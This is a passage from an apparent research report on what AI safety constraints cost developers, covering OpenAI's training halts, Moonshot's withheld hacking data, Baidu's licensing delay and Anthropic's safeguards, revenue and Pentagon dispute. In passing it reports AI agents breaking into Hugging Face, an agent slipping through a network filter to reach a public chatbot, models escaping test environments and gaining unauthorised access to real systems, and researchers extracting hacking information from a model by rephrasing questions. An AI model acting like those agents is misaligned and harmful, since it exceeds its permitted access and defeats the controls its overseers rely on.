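Cutting the hacking data doubled the model's failure rate on the hacking test, from 9.5% to 19%. With the data, the model would have beaten DeepSeek's rival open model by almost five points, but the released version trails it by almost five. This is a small, clear case of a developer losing its lead because of a one-sided constraint. However, Moonshot wanted to limit this ability, so much of the loss was intended. The customers who might miss the ability are those who look for weaknesses in their own software.

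The other scores show that a model with this constraint can be competitive at programming. They don't show whether the constraint lowered those scores, because Moonshot published a comparison with and without the data only for hacking. The improvements over Kimi K3 don't show this either, since the new model also had much more training. If leaving out the data lowered its Terminal-Bench score by one point, the model would otherwise have scored 66.7% and passed Claude Opus 5.5.

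### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence of how much safety constraints delay developers. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that the company paused some work on Astra and delayed its wider release.

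OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it tried smaller ones. The company wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that chief executive Sam Altman still expected to release a new model soon but said the pause would affect later ones.

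On 20 September an agent in a test environment found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI then halted its latest models' training, evaluation and tool use until 1 October. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running, but that the company decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one. OpenAI therefore lost the work in that run as well as the 11 days of the pause.

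OpenAI then set a lasting limit: its frontier models may no longer use the internet while they train, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments that replaced internet access and how the company's strongest models attack them to find weaknesses. The limit may cost more than the halt in the long run, because OpenAI has to build and maintain a substitute for what its models used to find online.

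Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was due to safety. Liu quotes some internet users who suspect that a company could blame safety for a training run that had gone badly. If OpenAI would have repeated some of this work anyway, the halts set it back less than their length suggests.

### Baidu's wait

China provides the clearest case of a legal duty that delayed a frontier product. Baidu presented ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August, a wait that Abiri describes as about six months. Baidu could keep working on the model in the meantime, and it announced a new version in June. It therefore lost months of public use, and whatever it would have learned from those users, but not months of training.

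Baidu's Chinese rivals needed approval too, and regulators cleared several of them at the same time as Baidu. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The constraint was mostly shared in China, so Baidu lost less ground there than an American developer would if it alone had to wait six months for a licence.

### What a delay costs in capability

METR measures AI progress by the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and has reached up to 27 hours. If a halt of d days puts a developer exactly d days behind, and the horizon doubles every T days, the developer's shortfall is:

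shortfall = 1 − 2^(−d/T)

A one-month delay leaves a developer 1 − 2^(−1/3.6), or about 18%, short, so it reaches about 22 hours instead of 27. An 11-day halt leaves it about 7% short, at 25 hours.

The result depends on the pace of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 135 days in 2025 and about 210 days over the longer term. The same delay costs more capability when the whole field is moving faster:

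| Delay | Doubling every 110 days | Doubling every 135 days | Doubling every 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| One month | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| Three months | 44% | 37% | 26% |
| Six months | 69% | 61% | 45% |

These figures are upper bounds on a developer's losses from a halt of a given length, because they hold only if all progress stops and the developer never catches up. OpenAI stopped only part of its work in the August pause, and its researchers could still run smaller experiments. During any halt, they can also design the next run and learn from what rivals publish. New chips keep arriving, and some of the freed computing power can go to other projects. The company can also recover some of the lost time by running the postponed work on more chips.

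The whole delay can still be longer than the announced halt. After the two-week halt in August, many of OpenAI's research projects stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and the run it abandoned in September had begun before the halt. If these problems delayed the company by a month in total, the bound is 18% rather than 7%.

Errors in METR's measurements have a fairly small effect on the estimated shortfall from a one-month delay. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how long people need for each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A change of that size would put the shortfall between 16% and 19%. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor does not affect the percentage.

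A model with an 18% shorter task length is not necessarily 18% worse. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Buyers may not notice the difference between task lengths of 25 and 27 hours, or may care more about price.

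The halts were short compared with the gap between countries. Eleven days is between 1.5% and 3% of the one-to-two-year lead that Alexander attributes to American computing power. Moonshot rates K3.1 Pro as worse at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months, and 11 days is about an eighth of three months. Even a full month's halt would leave most of either lead intact.

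A few weeks can decide who is ahead among the closest rivals. Only 0.7 points separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, and one new release can close a gap that small. But OpenAI's rivals could not take full advantage of its delay. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't need to slow down, but Beijing Business Today reports that after its own models escaped from test environments, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused inessential training. When two competitors both slow down, each loses less ground to the other than it would by slowing down alone, though both may lose ground to a developer that carries on.

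## Whether customers left or rewarded constrained AI developers

A constraint may raise a developer's expenses or slow its work without changing its sales. It can affect sales in three ways. Some buyers may choose the product because it is safer. Others may switch to a less restricted one, as a security tester might have done when Moonshot left hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government can also open or close a market to the developer, whatever other buyers want.

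Whether customers left or rewarded a developer over a safeguard can't be determined from its total sales alone. Suppose a developer with 1,000 customers adds a safeguard, gains 60 customers who value it, and loses 50 who dislike it. A government then bars another 100 from using the model, leaving the developer with 910. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that customers disliked the safeguard, although it attracted more of them than it drove away.

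Anthropic is the most useful developer to follow because it adopted several constraints its rivals did not share and published its revenue when it prepared to go public.

### Two restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics who regard the company's warnings about its models as marketing. If the cynics are right, the publicity may have offset some of the sales Anthropic gave up.

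Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, it matches Mythos in general intelligence but passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's claim that fewer than 5% of sessions involve such a handoff.

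That average could hide a serious problem for a few customers. If 5% of customers met the weaker model in 70% of their sessions, and everyone else met it in 0.5%, the overall rate would be about 4%. A security company in the first group might look for another supplier, while an accountant in the second would hardly notice the weaker model.

Anthropic also made its safeguards harder to accept by at first hiding when it applied them. Fortune (2026) reports that this angered AI researchers and that the company later apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Customers who don't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer may blame the model.

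### Buyers who could not accept data retention

Another constraint that came with Fable 5 clearly kept some buyers away. Anthropic began storing customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, even where it had previously agreed to store nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that attackers can spread their work across many sessions and accounts, so the company can't detect them by checking each exchange separately and then deleting it.

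Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive data. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models.

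In August OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. Anthropic softened its data retention policy at the start of September, less than three months after releasing Fable 5. Its new system lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software scans it and sends any warnings to the customer. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the option was available by 23 November.

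These buyers objected to Anthropic holding their data, not to safety monitoring itself. Their complaints led to a better design, much as Porter would have expected, although Anthropic had imposed the constraint on itself. Most of the benefit probably comes from recovering business the company lost because of the 30-day rule. The new system is an innovation offset only to the extent that buyers prefer it to the old service, which had no storage or long-term monitoring. Some may, because the new system also protects them by looking for stolen passwords.

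Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, so there is no price from which to judge how much buyers value it. The company says it worked with more than 100 customers on the design, but Help Net Security points out that these were a self-selected group of large buyers. The redesign may protect outsiders less well, because Anthropic's employees no longer have to review the warnings. If a customer ignores a warning about its own staff, other people could be left at risk.

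### Seventeen billion dollars in a quarter

Anthropic's sales grew about twelvefold in a year while it was adopting these constraints. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, more than half of it from businesses.

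The two companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue. OpenAI would record $80 for a similar sale. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion a year for OpenAI was based on Anthropic's method, and that OpenAI's own method gave about $50 billion. If the same ratio applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would be $14 billion under Anthropic's method. The difference in accounting could therefore explain more than half of the gap between the companies.

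Anthropic would still be ahead, but this doesn't show that customers were paying for safety, because the whole market was growing. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, puts businesses' spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total. A company that kept its share of that market would have quadrupled its sales. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold, so market growth leaves roughly a threefold increase unexplained.

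Customers may have chosen Anthropic's models for their capability rather than their safeguards. Forrester called Fable 5 the most capable model available to the public, and a buyer who chose it for that reason accepted the safeguards that came with it. Much of Anthropic's growth also came before the restricted releases. VentureBeat reports that the share of businesses paying for Anthropic's products quadrupled in the year to April 2026, when the company had only just announced Mythos Preview.

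Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and presumably helped it keep or win customers. If a developer has too few chips to serve everyone who wants its model, a safeguard can drive some customers away without reducing sales, because others take their place. The loss would reduce sales only once the developer had spare capacity.

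The same accounts show that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but not how much of the slowdown came from safety constraints driving customers away. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third, the first full quarter after Fable 5's release. The increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to the data retention rule, which was a safety constraint, but also to several unpopular Opus models, an impressive new rival from OpenAI and perhaps the season.

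### The Pentagon's designation

The US military is the clearest example of a customer that wanted a less restricted product. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

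In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, whereas an ordinary customer would have withdrawn only its own business. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers.

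The courts have disagreed because the government relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

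The $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic, which takes in that much in little more than a day at its third-quarter rate. The loss of other customers could be larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that many customers did any of these things.

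Data from Ramp, an American expense management company, suggest that most customers didn't leave Anthropic. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that in January, before the order to federal agencies, 19.5% of businesses using Ramp paid for Anthropic's products and 35.9% paid for OpenAI's. By April, Anthropic's share had risen to 34.4% and OpenAI's had fallen to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

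Anthropic's share had risen by 2.8 points in January and then rose by about 5 points a month. The dispute may have attracted customers, or the growth may have been unrelated. Either way, the designation did not cause business customers to leave in large numbers. But The Decoder notes that Ramp counts how many companies pay a developer, not how much they spend, so the data could miss a large defence contractor that cut its spending but kept its account.

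### Eighteen days without Fable

A government can also close a market because a developer's safeguards are too weak. The US government issued its order against foreign users three days after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Roytburg cites reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had obtained information about software flaws from Fable by rephrasing their questions, and had told the White House.

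Anthropic called the problem minor and said rival models could produce the same information. If so, the order punished one developer for an ability that others were still selling. The difference in treatment later narrowed. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after Fable went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. The stricter safeguards were a condition of access to the market, so they had commercial value whether or not any customer wanted them.

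The lasting damage is uncertain. FutureSearch, which forecast the order's effect on Anthropic's value, estimated that lifting it reversed half to three-quarters of the damage in its pessimistic scenario. This forecast concerns investors and does not measure lost sales. Foreign customers who learned that Washington could cut off their supplier may have started looking for alternatives at home, but that shift would take more than 18 days to appear.

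### What failures have cost

Developers also lose money when safety fails. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the ways an incident can hurt a developer: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. OpenAI has already experienced some of these effects. It paused research and added expensive monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

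The legal costs are still unknown. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If the state wins, OpenAI will have more reason to pay for safeguards that protect outsiders. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

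The European Commission plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest fine that could follow equals about 11 days of a developer's sales, or $1.2 billion for OpenAI at its third-quarter rate. Restricting a model's access to the European market could cost the developer more, because it would lose sales for as long as the restriction lasted.

Customers have not visibly punished OpenAI. Ramp data from August, a month after the break-in, showed the company recovering among American businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Those data may largely reflect purchases customers made before they knew about the break-in.

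Later figures are less favourable but no easier to interpret. At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). But *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by all of Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October, so a weak market could explain OpenAI's result without any loss of trust. Customers who did want a safer supplier also had no obvious alternative, because Anthropic had reported on 30 July that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

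### What business buyers respond to

Business customers can easily leave a developer. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as minimal. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from the August data that businesses choose models based on performance, price and restrictions on data, and does not list protection of the public as a reason. The restrictions on data fit the dispute over data retention.

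Buyers can say that they value safety without paying for it, so a survey that makes them choose between realistic offers would be better than one that asks about safety directly. For example, it could offer a model that costs $40,000 a year and one that costs $43,000 but has passed an outside audit, although the buyers' choices would still be hypothetical.

Developers' own records would be more reliable. For example, Anthropic's improved filters wrongly refuse about 3,300 fewer requests per million ordinary requests than the 2025 version did. If Anthropic compared customers' usage before and after such a change, it could estimate how much business it had lost to unnecessary refusals.

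Sales of certified systems are harder to interpret because buyers may have no choice. For instance, Anthropic tells customers who use its services under American health privacy law that only certain configurations give them access to its most capable models. A hospital that buys one of these configurations needs to obey the law, so its purchase doesn't show that it would otherwise pay for safety. A government may therefore be able to create a market for safer AI by regulating buyers as well as developers.

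### A study that could isolate the effect

The retention rule is a natural experiment that a researcher with access to Anthropic's records could study. It changed the terms for customers who had zero-retention agreements but not for those whose data Anthropic already stored for as long as the rule requires. The researcher could compare the two groups' spending before June, during the summer and after September. If spending grew by 10% over the summer among the affected customers and by 40% among the others, the rule probably reduced the affected customers' spending growth by about 30 percentage points. The evidence would be stronger if the gap closed once Anthropic relaxed the rule. But banks and hospitals may adopt AI more slowly than other companies for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the result would apply only to data retention.

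A randomised trial would be better. A developer could offer the same model at the same price to new business customers who agreed to take part, and assign each at random to one of four groups. Half would get an additional safeguard. Half of each group would also see an independent report on how safe their version was. These invented results show why both parts matter:

| Customers who renew after six months | Without the report | With the report |
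|---|---|---|
| Without the additional safeguard | 80% | 78% |
| With the additional safeguard | 76% | 84% |

Here the developer loses 4 points by adding the safeguard when customers can't see its benefit, and gains 6 points when they can. A trial without the report would have shown only the loss. The developer would need roughly 1,100 customers in each group to reliably detect a difference of 5 points.

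The researchers should also record what each customer spends with rival developers, because a customer can renew a contract and still move most of its work elsewhere. They could not ethically remove basic protection against weapons or serious hacking from half the customers, so the trial could test only safeguards beyond that minimum. The trial also could not measure how governments respond, and in Anthropic's case governments closed markets faster than any group of customers left.
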